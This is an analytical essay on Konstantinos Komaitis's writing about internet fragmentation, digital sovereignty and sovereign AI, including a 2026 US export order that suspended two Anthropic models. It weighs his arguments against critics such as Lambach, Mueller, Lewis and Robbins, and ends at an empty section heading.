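# Konstantinos Komaitis on internet fragmentation and fragmented AI governance

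## What Komaitis means by internet fragmentation

Konstantinos Komaitis is an internet policy specialist who has long argued that the internet should remain a single, open, global network. He taught internet policy for seven years at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow and published a book on domain name regulation in 2010. He joined the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes open standards and wider access, in July 2012, according to his contributor profile, CircleID's *Konstantinos Komaitis*. He stayed almost ten years and became a senior director. He has since worked on data governance at The New York Times and held a fellowship at the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. He is now a resident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where he leads work on global digital governance and democracy, according to his staff page, DFRLab's *Konstantinos Komaitis*.

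Much of Komaitis's work concerns internet fragmentation, meaning technical, governmental or commercial action that stops the internet from working as one open, interoperable network. The popular word "splinternet" refers to the extreme outcome, an internet broken into separate national or regional networks, but Komaitis uses "fragmentation" much more broadly.

### How separate networks form one internet

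The internet consists of independent networks run by internet providers, universities, companies and governments. No central authority decides how they connect. There were 68,577 of these networks on 23 June 2020, according to the Internet Society's *The Internet Way of Networking* (2020), a white paper on what distinguishes the internet from other computer networks.

Suppose someone in Glasgow opens a website hosted in Nairobi. The Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many computers, translates the site's name into a numerical address. The computer in Glasgow divides its request into small packets and writes the address on each. Its provider passes the packets to a neighbouring network, which passes them to another, until they arrive. Neighbouring networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach, using a shared routing language called the Border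 Gateway Protocol, and each network uses this information to choose where to send the packets. Every machine along the way follows the Internet Protocol (IP), the common format for packets and addresses. The provider in Glasgow needs agreements with its neighbours, but not with the network in Nairobi. Many of these are "peering" agreements, under which two networks exchange traffic directly, often without payment.

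A few things need worldwide coordination, because website names and machines' public addresses must be unique. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the DNS, regional registries hand out blocks of addresses, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards, which operators adopt voluntarily. In these bodies, companies, engineers, civil society and governments make the rules together, an approach called multistakeholder governance. The alternative is a forum in which governments decide, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

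Komaitis led the Internet Society's work on the IANA transition, the best-known test of the multistakeholder model. The United States government had overseen the internet's central registries of names, addresses and protocol numbers, known as the IANA functions. In March 2014 it announced that it would hand that role to the global multistakeholder community. Two years of public discussion followed before the plan was ready to carry out, as Komaitis recounted at the time on CircleID.

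### The Internet Way of Networking

In 2019 the Internet Society began to write down what a network needs to count as part of the internet. The resulting framework, the Internet Way of Networking, lists five "critical properties".

| Property | What it means in practice | What would damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible infrastructure with a common protocol | Any network can join by finding a willing neighbour and running IP | A gatekeeper who decides who may connect, or users left on incompatible versions of IP |
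| Open architecture of interoperable, reusable building blocks | Engineers can add or replace one layer without redesigning the others | Closed equipment in the path, such as firewalls that block any new protocol they do not recognise |
| Decentralised management and a single distributed routing system | Each network chooses its own neighbours and routes | Central or regional control over where traffic goes |
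| Common global identifiers | An address or a domain name means the same thing everywhere | A second address system that cannot reach the first, or rival versions of the DNS |
| Technology-neutral, general-purpose network | Operators pass packets on without regard to their content | Duties to inspect traffic, or a design built around one use |

The internet can fragment without anyone intending it. The original address format, IPv4, has too few addresses for the number of devices, so engineers designed a larger one, IPv6. This left the internet with two address systems, and a device with only an IPv4 address cannot exchange data with an IPv6 device unless something translates between them. The Internet Society thinks fear of this split is one reason the transition has been so slow and expensive.

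The properties describe an ideal. The Internet Society's *Internet Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2020), a guide to applying them, admits that they may never have existed in pure form. A law can therefore move the internet away from one of the properties without breaking the internet itself. The framework shows the direction of a change but sets no threshold beyond which the internet stops being one network.

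The toolkit borrows its method from environmental impact assessment. An assessor takes a proposed law or technology and asks how it would affect each property of the internet. A 2021 version adds a second set of questions about "enablers", the conditions that help the internet be open, globally connected, secure and trustworthy.

Data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country, was one of the first subjects the Internet Society assessed this way. Its *Internet Way of Networking Use Case* (2020) applies three of the five properties. Localisation would reduce accessibility, the first property, because a company that runs a web portal would have to pay for separate storage in every country with such a law, and some companies would stay away. It would interfere with decentralised routing because the fastest or safest place to keep data may be in another country.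 It would also threaten neutrality if operators had to know what a packet contains before they could tell whether it may leave the country.

These harms are not equally certain. Most localisation laws of the time covered data "at rest", meaning data stored on a disk, and applied to the companies that processed it. The Internet Society concedes that such laws were unlikely to force immediate changes on network operators. The extra cost to service providers follows directly from the laws, but the damage to routing and neutrality depends on the prediction that requirements will "filter down over time". That prediction is stronger for rules on data in transit. Article 29 of a Chinese draft regulation, for example, addressed routing directly by saying that when users in China visit local websites, their traffic should not pass through servers abroad. The use case also leaves out what a government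 or its citizens might gain from keeping data in the country.

It is hard to say how much of this framework is Komaitis's own work. The Society published the white paper and the use case without naming authors. Komaitis, then the Society's senior director of policy strategy and development, spoke for the toolkit when it came out and told Euronews, in *Splinter-net?*, that it was part of "a much bigger conversation about understanding and protecting the internet". Colleagues presented it too, Andrei Robachevsky in 2021 and Carl Gahnberg in 2022. A closer link is *The Silver Lining Of Internet Regulation*, an article Komaitis wrote for Techdirt in August 2020. Three of its sentences on data localisation reappear word for word in the unsigned use case a month later. He may have drafted the passage or drawn on a text that several staff shared. In *Internet Fragmentation*, Komaitis (2023) credits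 the toolkit to the Society and notes that it deals only with technical fragmentation, which is narrower than his own definition of fragmentation.

### Three types and seven dimensions

Komaitis wrote that paper for EU Cyber Direct, a cyber diplomacy project funded by the European Union. He writes that concern about fragmentation dates to the 1990s but became mainstream after Edward Snowden disclosed the United States' mass surveillance programme in 2013. Governments responded with plans to keep data, and in some cases traffic, within their borders. Deutsche Telekom proposed routing regional traffic only through domestic connections, but the plan was never implemented.

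People in the debate mean different things by "fragmentation". Engineers mean obstacles in the infrastructure that keep networks from working together. Companies tend to mean national rules that restrict the flow of data, and civil society groups mean censorship and other limits on access to content. Komaitis accepts all these meanings as valid and wants people to treat them as complementary, since otherwise the camps "will continue to talk past each other".

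Komaitis adopts three types of fragmentation from a 2016 report for the World Economic Forum by William Drake, Vinton Cerf and Wolfgang Kleinwächter. Technical fragmentation covers conditions in the infrastructure that keep systems from exchanging packets fully, or keep the internet from working consistently at every endpoint. Governmental fragmentation covers state policies that stop people from using the internet to publish, share or reach information, or make it harder. Commercial fragmentation covers business practices that do the same.

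He also lists seven "dimensions" of fragmentation, drawing on earlier work by Jonah Force Hill, and says that the list is not final:

- threats to the DNS, above all rival root servers (the machines at the top of the directory), which would cut their users off from the global internet
- the slow move from IPv4 to IPv6
- the blocking and filtering of content, for which China is his plainest example, though democracies also block material over copyright or child sexual abuse
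- the breakdown of peering and interconnection agreements
- data localisation
- "walled gardens", in which a company keeps users inside its own environment
- the failure of open standards processes, for instance if governments moved standard-setting from bodies like the IETF to intergovernmental ones

Several of these fit more than one type. For example, peering can break down because a large provider discriminates against a competitor's service, or because a state changes the terms on which networks connect.

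The items on this list all constrain the internet's openness, and Komaitis counts any such constraint as fragmentation, whether the openness is technical, economic or social. This definition is very broad. He cites the OECD's view that economic openness falls when access providers face little competition and charge more. Taken literally, the definition means that an expensive broadband monopoly in one town fragments the internet, even if every subscriber can reach every website.

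Komaitis also thinks the effects are hard to measure, for two reasons. Fragmentation builds up over years as policies accumulate, so there is seldom a single event to compare conditions before and after. Its real impact is also on users, who have a narrower choice of information and face more government control over what they see. The second reason explains who is harmed better than why the harm is hard to measure, although harm spread thinly over many people is certainly harder to count than a failed connection. Some dimensions are easier to measure, such as IPv6 adoption, which he reports was above the global average of 30% in only 32 economies. He has no comparable measure for fragmentation as a whole, so although he claims it is "now a reality", he cannot measure how bad it is or how fast it is growing.

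### GDPR, South Korea and the app stores

Three of Komaitis's own examples show how much ground the definition covers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. When it took effect in 2018, many companies outside Europe blocked European users from their content rather than work out how to comply. A reader in Paris could not open a page that a reader in Chicago could, which fits the governmental type of fragmentation even though the companies chose to block. Komaitis writes that the companies found ways to comply over time, and he uses the case to show that rules with legitimate aims tend to do little damage in the end. He does not say how many sites left or came back. He attributes the recovery partly to the law's "widespread influence", which limits how far the lesson applies, because companies have more reason to adapt to the rules of a market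 as large as the European Union than to the unusual rules of a small country.

South Korea's case involves a more basic part of the internet, the interconnection between networks. Under its "sending party network pays" rules, the network that sends traffic pays the network that receives it. Popular content generates a lot of outgoing traffic, so providers that host it pay more. Komaitis says the result is an internet that tends to be "burdensome, expensive and of low quality". He raised the case because the European Commission was considering a similar charge on large content companies. Under the Internet Society's framework, the Korean rules interfere with decentralised management because the state now sets terms that networks used to negotiate with each other. Korean networks still use the same addresses as the rest of the world and exchange packets with it, so on this evidence the rules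 made connection worse and more expensive but did not cut it. The paper contains no figures on prices or speeds, and refers readers to work by K.S. Park, including an article co-written with Komaitis.

Komaitis's commercial example is the app store. He writes that a store's terms "lock" users into its walled garden, though he adds that this affects only that store's users. CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online also kept their subscribers in closed environments in the 1980s and 1990s, but later opened them. An app store controls which software people can easily install, but the phone still has an ordinary internet address and usually a browser. This control weakens the freedom to launch a service without anyone's permission, which the Internet Society counts among the main benefits of open architecture, but it doesn't affect the routing system or the global identifiers.

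Komaitis thus uses "fragmentation" for a temporary loss of access to some websites, a lasting change in what networks pay each other, and a company's control over software on its own devices. No part of the internet separated from the rest in any of these cases. The broad definition still has some merit, because it matters little to users whether a law, a contract or a protocol blocks them, and a definition limited to infrastructure would miss most of the restrictions they meet.

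But the term is too broad to serve as a diagnosis. It does not indicate how serious a case is, and it covers cases that call for opposite treatment. Komaitis wants governments to be more careful about regulation that fragments the internet, but he supports more regulation to deal with closed platforms, in the form of the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's competition law for the largest platforms. The paper does contain material for finer distinctions. Komaitis separates intended from unintended effects, and he observes that a disruption's impact depends on the layer where it occurs. Rival root servers would affect nearly everyone, while an app store would affect only its customers. He also writes that the internet "is, generally, global", at least in its infrastructure. That is consistent with fragmentation being "now a reality" only if most of the fragmentation he means is above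 the infrastructure, in services, content and markets.

### Has the internet always been fragmented?

By then, the political scientist Daniel Lambach had questioned whether the internet was ever whole. Lambach (2019), in *The internet is already fragmented*, describes what he calls territorialisation, in which people and institutions mark out spaces online and claim control over them. States do it with laws, companies with sign-up requirements and limits on interoperability, and ordinary users with closed chat groups. National and corporate territories overlap, in his example, when German courts try to enforce national law against Facebook. This has gone on since the internet began, and the internet has kept working. He thinks the alarm about fragmentation rests on an outdated idea of territory as a sealed container, which makes every border seem to break up the internet.

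In *'Splinternets'*, a study for the European Parliament, Perarnaud, Rossi and colleagues (2022) also start from the view that the internet is by nature a collection of fragmented networks, which open standards and the DNS allow people to experience as one. They worry more than Lambach about what might upset that balance.

Komaitis's paper does not mention Lambach, but it suggests a reply to him. Komaitis also says that the internet is not a "monolith", so his argument does not require that it was once unified. He is concerned that fragmentation accumulates over years until it becomes systemic, and that a network that depends on trust between its operators can survive many small restrictions and still grow weaker. If so, the internet's survival so far is poor evidence about the next decade. Lambach concedes part of this. He warns that national domain name systems could cause far more destructive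 fragmentation than any seen so far, and a threat to the DNS is also the first item on Komaitis's list.

The reply works well for the DNS and routing, where many people depend on a few shared systems, but it is much weaker for walled gardens. Komaitis's own history of America Online and its rivals describes closed spaces that opened again while the internet grew, as Lambach would expect. To show that today's restrictions are adding up to something worse, Komaitis would need a measure of fragmentation, which he says is very hard to produce. By 2026 he considered wholly separate national networks unlikely.

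### What Komaitis asked of Europe

Komaitis's practical aim in the paper was to persuade the European Union to make its laws match its speeches in favour of an open internet. He thought its pursuit of "digital sovereignty" was undermining some of those speeches. He takes three options from the Parliament's study: keep the status quo, embrace fragmentation, or fight it. He calls fighting it the only real option.

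In the study itself, Perarnaud and colleagues proposed a fourth option, which was to treat fragmentation as a matter of fundamental rights. They found that each of the other three, including a consistent fight against fragmentation, either had serious drawbacks for the Union's legal obligations and fundamental rights or lacked consistency. Under the fourth option, a government could still limit the unity of the internet, but each limit would have to be proportionate, and private companies would have to respect the same freedoms. This handles the GDPR better than a general fight against fragmentation does, because the test is whether the gain in privacy justifies the loss of access. Komaitis leaves this option off his list, but he adopts much of it when he recommends basing all European internet regulation on human rights and proportionality.

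Komaitis also wants Europe to write rules together with other jurisdictions, after a period in which it regulated "in isolation". New laws should go through an assessment of whether the rule solves the problem, how its benefits compare with any fragmentation it causes, and who bears the costs. Such an assessment would fill a gap in the Internet Society's data localisation case, which counted only costs. Trade agreements should include terms against data localisation, as the Trans-Pacific and North American agreements already do. Europe should also support open standards bodies, resist moving their work to the ITU, and pay for infrastructure in places with poor connections. Komaitis does not expect these measures to end fragmentation, which he thinks keeps changing its form.

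## Digital sovereignty and sovereign AI

Komaitis's 2023 complaint about Europe continued an argument he had been making since at least 2020 against digital sovereignty, a state's claim to control the data, infrastructure and services it depends on. At first he treated it as a European "obsession". By February 2026 he was describing the same policies as insurance against the United States. He still expected them to damage the internet, but he had changed his explanation of why governments adopt them and part of his account of the internet itself.

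### Europe and a network without a centre

In February 2020 Ursula von der Leyen, the new president of the European Commission, defined "tech sovereignty" as Europe's capability to make its own choices, based on its own values and rules. That September, Komaitis, in *Europe's pursuit of digital sovereignty could affect the future of the Internet*, warned that the policy was dangerous and perhaps irreversible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

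1. The internet's independent networks connect voluntarily, so it has no centre of control.
2. A network with no centre cannot obey a single authority at the top.
3. The lack of a central authority is also what lets anyone take part and benefit from innovation and global connectivity.
4. Digital sovereignty tries to impose authority on the internet.

He concludes that it would reduce those benefits and could have unintended consequences for governments too.

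The last premise is the problem, because von der Leyen claimed authority over Europe's choices, not over the whole internet. Komaitis grants in the same article that Europe "should feel free" to make its own rules online. His argument shows that nobody can run the entire internet from one place, but not that governments cannot each control the part inside their borders. His own example of China suggests that they can, since he writes that it has produced a version of the internet that departs significantly from the free and open original. If so, sovereignty is possible, and the dispute is over what countries must give up for it.

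Komaitis's European examples differ a lot in how much they would interfere with the way networks connect, though he treats them all as one trend. GAIA-X was a Franco-German plan for a "federated cloud architecture". The Commission's security strategy aimed to reduce dependence on infrastructure abroad, which reminded him of Russia's sovereign internet law. He thought the GDPR and the planned Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, would ring-fence European data to help European firms, although he also called the Act a unique opportunity to tackle some of the internet's biggest problems. Building a European cloud need not interfere with how networks connect, but requiring traffic to stay within borders would.

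He also wrote that the internet succeeded partly because its architecture "was not an outcome of politics". He said its design was "never the expression of a hegemon" and came from a consensus among government, companies and engineers.

### The sovereignty trap

In a February 2024 blog post, the chip designer Nvidia defined sovereign AI as a country's ability to produce AI with its own "infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". By May it was reporting sovereign AI as a multibillion-dollar line of business. Komaitis responded that July in DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap*, written with Esteban Ponce de León, Trisha Ray, Kenton Thibaut and Kevin Klyman.

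They worry about the word "sovereignty" as much as the technology. China declared the internet subject to its sovereign jurisdiction in a 2010 white paper. A year later it joined Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing a United Nations code that called internet policy "the sovereign right of states". China has since tried to move internet governance from multistakeholder bodies to intergovernmental ones. The five authors think that companies and democracies that adopt the language of sovereignty may unintentionally help this effort, and they describe three "traps".

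One risk is that countries will collaborate less. AI raises problems that no country or company can solve alone, such as the climate effects of large models, and the authors think internet governance has shown that such problems require cooperation. Countries that build AI in isolation would be less open about how they govern it, and their systems would bring fewer benefits. Harsh limits on moving data across borders would make this worse by cutting developers off from information they need. The argument is weak where it treats sovereign AI as isolated AI. A government can pay for its own model and still publish its safety tests or sign up to international rules, and the authors give no example of a national AI project that reduced cooperation.

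Another trap is that sovereign AI, which to some people means taking back control from big American technology companies, can also mean that the state alone decides and guarantees people's rights. The authors find this especially worrying for generative AI, because large models are hard to interpret and take immense resources to build, which tends to centralise power. A government that treats data as a national resource might increase surveillance to collect it, or to monitor what leaves the country. Officials also tend to have a more rigid idea of national identity than civil society groups, so the datasets they sponsor may harm marginalised people.

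The remaining trap is weaponisation. A model's output reflects its training data, so a security system trained on material that endorses autocracy might flag opposition politicians or journalists as threats. The evidence cited is China, where the government already censors the output of domestic language models. This shows what an authoritarian government can do with models it controls, but it is much weaker evidence that a democracy with its own model would do the same.

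The authors accept that countries' demand for more autonomy is real, especially in the "Global Majority", their term for most of the world outside the rich West. They agree that AI works better for people when developers build and test it where those people live. They also write that calls for digital sovereignty stem from "real concerns" that the United States could shut down critical infrastructure on its own. They object, however, to "sovereignty for sovereignty's sake".

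A footnote lists several routes to sovereign AI: buying chips and building data centres, training or fine-tuning a national model, assembling datasets in national languages, and denying foreigners access to domestic resources. The paper focuses on data, which narrows the argument further and is a large restriction in a reply to a company that sells chips.

A country can buy chips without stopping any data from crossing its border, so most of the argument about collaboration and surveillance does not apply. Buying chips still raises a question of rights, because someone must decide who may use a scarce national computer. Some national projects fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model, according to an analysis on Lawfare, a law and security site. Such projects rely on work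 published abroad, so they are hardly isolated. The warning about weaponisation still applies to them, because whoever picks the fine-tuning data can influence how the model answers political questions.

### The hidden sovereign

In *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border*, Komaitis (2026) argues that early internet governance worked because the United States, the country that other states want protection from, was dominant but restrained. Most of the root servers, core routing systems and backbone providers were on American soil and under American law, yet the US government did not dictate protocols or seize the DNS.

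Komaitis borrows here from Carl Schmitt, the German legal theorist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when to suspend the normal rules. By that definition, a government can be sovereign while rarely acting, and Komaitis calls the United States the internet's "hidden sovereign". He now applies this idea even to the IANA transition, on which he had worked, arguing that Washington kept its structural leverage and so its sovereignty "was not abolished; it was deferred".

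Komaitis describes cloud platforms, undersea cables, chip supply chains, sanctions, and export controls on advanced chips and AI models as sources of latent power, meaning power that changes other people's behaviour even when nobody uses it. Other governments cannot be sure that Washington will never use these against them, so they protect themselves early by storing data at home, building national clouds and rewriting procurement rules. He calls this "anticipatory sovereignty". Each measure looks reasonable alone, but he expects that together they will make the network more territorial and brittle.

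Komaitis makes his central claim in a strong form and a mild one. In the strong form, states are fragmenting the internet because they cannot rule out future American abuse, not because of any past abuse. In the mild form, they act "not only in response to past actions" but also in anticipation of future ones. The mild form is easier to defend, because one of his main examples is the spread of data localisation after Snowden disclosed surveillance that had already happened. Komaitis answers that no coercion followed, only the knowledge of how far America could reach. But a government whose citizens the United States had spied on had already been harmed.

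### What changed between 2020 and 2026

The "hidden sovereign" is compatible with Komaitis's 2020 claim that the internet's design was never the expression of a hegemon. That claim was about who designed the protocols, and he still says that engineers did it by consensus, without orders from Washington. Decentralised protocols can run on infrastructure that a few companies own in one country.

Komaitis has changed his position on other points in the 2020 article. He wrote then that the internet's architecture "was not an outcome of politics", but in 2026 he writes that it "carried the imprint of American law, markets, and entrepreneurial culture". He had argued that the internet could obey no single authority because it had no centre. He now argues that one government can shape what happens across much of it, through the companies and infrastructure in its jurisdiction. He also describes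 as "risk management" what he had earlier presented as a European obsession.

This weakens Komaitis's original argument against Europe. In 2020 he could object that Europe wanted to control a network that nobody controlled. But if the network always depended on American restraint, Europe was already subject to American power, and he needs to explain why that was better than Europe exercising more power of its own.

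The shift had begun by 2024, when Komaitis and his co-authors accepted the fear of an American shutdown as legitimate, though outsiders cannot tell which of them made that point. But he has not become a supporter of digital sovereignty. He calls Europe's rights-based rules a "geopolitical grab for leverage", and the remedies at the end of the 2026 essay would place formal limits on powerful states.

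### The export order of June 2026

Four months after the essay appeared, Washington used one of the levers Komaitis had listed. He does not seem to have commented on this, so applying his idea to it goes beyond what he has claimed.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. David Sacks, a former White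 House adviser, said a trusted partner had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

People abroad therefore lost access to both models at the same time as Americans, but kept access to Anthropic's other models. The ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government allowed a restricted release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Both models were available again on 1 July.

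The timing supports Komaitis. Europe's push for sovereignty came before the order, which suggests that governments do not only react to harm. *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty ‘package’* (Le Maistre, 2026) described the Commission's new measures on 4 June, eight days before the order. When the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, presented them, she said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (quoted in Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). The European Union and Canada were also ready to spend billions on domestic alternatives before the order, according to *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (Hendrix, 2026).

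Industrial policy could explain the same measures. The Centre for European Reform notes that some European technology executives describe sovereignty as a way to keep more of the profits in Europe. But it finds that the proposed cloud rules address only two risks, a foreign kill switch and foreign authorities' access to data. That is closer to Komaitis's explanation, although the concern about data access also follows a history of real surveillance.

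After 12 June it is harder to tell whether a policy anticipates action by Washington or reacts to it. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says the order reinforced a fear that Brussels already had. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) records calls for AI sovereignty from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. A concept that covers policies made both before and after Washington acts could be used to explain any policy.

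It implies that restoring access would not restore confidence, which might have turned out false. On 7 July, with both models back, the Commission published an action plan that still treated advanced AI as a matter of technological sovereignty. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commission's reasons were that most frontier development happens outside the Union and that opaque processes often determine who gets access. The plan is consistent with the implication but is weak evidence for it, because it was published within a week of the models' return and was probably well under way before then.

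Komaitis also expected companies to comply early, because defying Washington could do them so much harm. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) links this to the treatment of Anthropic, which author Adam Conner calls an "implicit threat" to every later frontier model. OpenAI itself described the limit as part of its ongoing work with the government. Four months on, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for such models, so it was unclear whether the rules prevented companies from sharing the models with foreign governments. This made it hard for those governments to plan.

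Parts of the episode don't fit Komaitis's account well. He thought Washington could tighten access incrementally, but it acted in one evening. He also described overreach as "effortless" when convenient. The order was easy to issue, but maintaining it threatened American commercial interests. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI, just as the administration was trying to sell more of it abroad. Rozenshtein likewise thought the government wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole industry. Komaitis gives little weight to the possibility that commercial interest may restrain Washington even where law does not.

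The order also shows which kinds of sovereignty would have helped. Customers abroad reach models like Fable 5 through servers in the United States, so they receive access and not the technology itself, as an analysis in Tech Policy Press points out. A country that stored all its data at home would still have lost Fable 5, but one running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, would have kept that model because no government can practically recall the files after publication. *The sovereignty trap* focuses on data and covers this kind of sovereign AI least, though the order made it the most attractive kind.

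### Can any state be sovereign online?

The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller thinks no country can have sovereignty online, not even the United States. Mueller (2020) argued in a keynote speech that sovereignty means supreme and exclusive authority. Computers sit on some state's territory, but once connected they share a virtual space that no state fully controls. A government that wants sovereignty must either disconnect and rule a "digital island", or defeat its rivals and rule the whole network. No major economy wants isolation, and only one state could win global control. A state can therefore have sovereignty or a globally connected internet, but not both, which Mueller calls the "jurisdictional paradox". If he is right, the United States was never the internet's sovereign, hidden or otherwise, and countries that hedge against the United States are pursuing a sovereignty they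 cannot have.

Komaitis held a similar view in 2020. His best reply today is that he means something more modest by "sovereignty". Countries that hedge want "the capacity to exit if necessary", which does not require supreme authority. Washington did not need supreme authority to take two models offline either, and Mueller himself said that the dominance of American chip companies gave the United States "great leverage".

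They agree on many of the facts, but Mueller's vocabulary is more exact. In June Washington used its power over a company in its own jurisdiction. That power would not have let it stop a German network from exchanging packets with a Japanese one, so "leverage" describes it better than "sovereignty". Mueller's chip example also counts against the strong form of anticipatory sovereignty, because China was moving towards its own chips and mobile operating system in reaction to American sanctions that had already harmed its companies.

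Mueller rejects the word "fragmentation" too. He considers the internet whole as long as its networks share the Internet Protocol. He calls what states are doing "alignment", an attempt to make authority online match national borders. Komaitis grants in the 2026 essay that the internet "remains technically interoperable", so his claim that states are fragmenting it depends on his broad definition of "fragmentation".

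### Is fragmentation bad?

A different objection accepts that sovereignty policies fragment the internet but questions whether this is harmful. In *A Trade-off worth making*, a paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, Robbins (2026) argues that critics of digital sovereignty usually take the harm for granted, and cites Komaitis's 2023 paper for the view that a unified internet promotes democratic values. The internet these critics defend runs on targeted advertising and mass collection of personal data. American regulators found that one data broker held over 3,000 categories of information on nearly every consumer in the country. Robbins thinks this business model erodes democracy, and that until the world agrees on adequate rules, states must protect their citizens even if this causes some fragmentation. States already require children's car seats to meet local safety standards,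 wherever the manufacturer is based.

Robbins also has an answer to the trap about weaponised systems. Abusive governments misuse police forces and courts too, and nobody concludes that states should do without them. Komaitis could reply that democracies put legal limits on their police, and that he and his co-authors asked for similar safeguards on state-backed AI.

Robbins and Komaitis disagree less than they seem to. Robbins is willing to accept some fragmentation, but not of the common protocols, where a split would do the most damage. Komaitis supports the Digital Markets Act and thinks the GDPR did little lasting harm. They disagree mainly about measures that depend on where a company or its data is located. Robbins defends rules that any firm can follow by changing its conduct, but an American cloud company may not be able to satisfy a European test for kill switches that way, because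 its own government can still give it orders. Robbins also calls fragmentation "a choice that companies make" in response to regulation. That describes the websites that blocked Europeans in 2018, but Anthropic had no lawful way to keep serving foreigners in June 2026.

Robbins is right on the main point, that Komaitis has not shown how much harm fragmentation does. But Robbins declines to "tally up" the internet's benefits and harms, and without a tally he cannot show that the trade is worth making either.

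## Competing AI rules and the lessons of internet governance

By November 2023 Komaitis had extended his concern about fragmentation to AI rules. *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023) describes a world split into "regulatory camps that are uncoordinated and often conflicting". Australia and India were relying on existing law, while the European Union and China were writing laws specifically for AI. The United States Congress could not agree on legislation, so President Biden had issued an executive order. AI companies had made their own commitments, which Komaitis dismissed as high-level and non-binding.

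International bodies were also involved in AI governance. The United Nations had a new advisory panel, the ITU held an annual AI summit, and UNESCO was working on ethics. The OECD, the G7 and the G20 had each endorsed principles, the BRICS countries had agreed to launch a study group, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty. Komaitis thought coordination was likely to break down because some of these bodies worked in isolation from each other.

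Komaitis shows that AI rules overlap more clearly than he shows that they conflict. Two sets of voluntary principles can both include transparency without causing problems, and he gives no example of a company that could not obey two countries' rules at once.

### Three lessons from the internet

Komaitis drew three lessons from about thirty years of internet governance:

- **Shared participation.** Neither governments nor companies can govern AI alone, because the questions are too many and too complicated. When many groups take part, they bring more knowledge and can correct mistakes as they go.
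- **Early inclusion of the Global South.** Governments tried to include poorer countries in internet policy at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a United Nations summit held in 2003 and 2005. A digital divide opened anyway, and he did not want AI to repeat it.
- **A voice for civil society.** Campaign groups remind states of their human rights obligations, and they help to balance companies' commercial interests against governments' political ones.

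All three lessons concern who takes part. They don't address what the rules should require or what happens if a powerful country ignores a rule everyone agreed on.

The camps still exist in late 2026. The European Union's AI Act covers high-risk uses and general-purpose models, but an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out that the June export order showed the US federal government can suspend an AI product without a new law from Congress. California and New York have passed their own AI safety laws. China remains a third regime. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, writes in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that government policy there is meant to "capture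 the corporates". The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The dialogue, which does not regulate anyone, meets again in New York in May 2027.

Attendance at such meetings has broadened, as Komaitis wanted. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar write in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that rich-country governments and technology companies dominated the first AI summits, in Britain in 2023 and South Korea in 2024. The Paris summit of 2025 had more civil society groups, but most participants were still American or European. The three writers consider India's summit in February 2026 the first with a globally representative audience.

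Influence has not necessarily followed. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *The Politics of Inevitability* that competition between American, Chinese and UN-led models is narrowing the choices of states with limited capacity. Mok thinks the summits have turned into roadshows whose hosts care more about investment deals than safety.

### A fragmented network and fragmented governance

Komaitis uses "fragmentation" broadly, which obscures a distinction that matters a lot for AI. James Lewis drew it in *Sovereignty and the Evolution of Internet Ideology*, a 2020 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He thinks the internet is unlikely to split into separate networks, because the economic damage would deter most countries. He sees the real risk as fragmented governance, in which networks would still exchange data, but under "many uncoordinated and often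 dissonant rules for data, privacy, and security". This would create friction, much as national currencies and telephone companies make it more expensive to trade or call across borders but do not prevent it.

AI rules can fragment in this second sense, but there was never a single AI network to break up. Mok observes that people once aspired to "one world, one Internet", whereas hardly anyone wants one world with one AI. Most users and governments would rather have several competing models. The main practical reason to keep the internet whole is that each network becomes more useful when it can reach all the others. This has no direct counterpart in AI, since someone in Brazil who uses a Chinese model can still email someone in Canada who uses an American one.

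Lewis worries about fragmented governance too, but rejects much of Komaitis's remedy. He wants like-minded democracies to coordinate their rules and considers seeking consensus with authoritarian states a waste of time. He also has little faith in private initiatives. In 1915 Henry Ford sailed to Europe with a party of clergy and academics to press for peace, and the warring powers mostly ignored them. Lewis calls Ford's passengers the forerunners of today's multistakeholder community. These democracies would probably agree on rules faster than a meeting of 163 countries, but their rules would cover fewer of the places where people build and use AI.

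### Protocols enforce themselves, but laws do not

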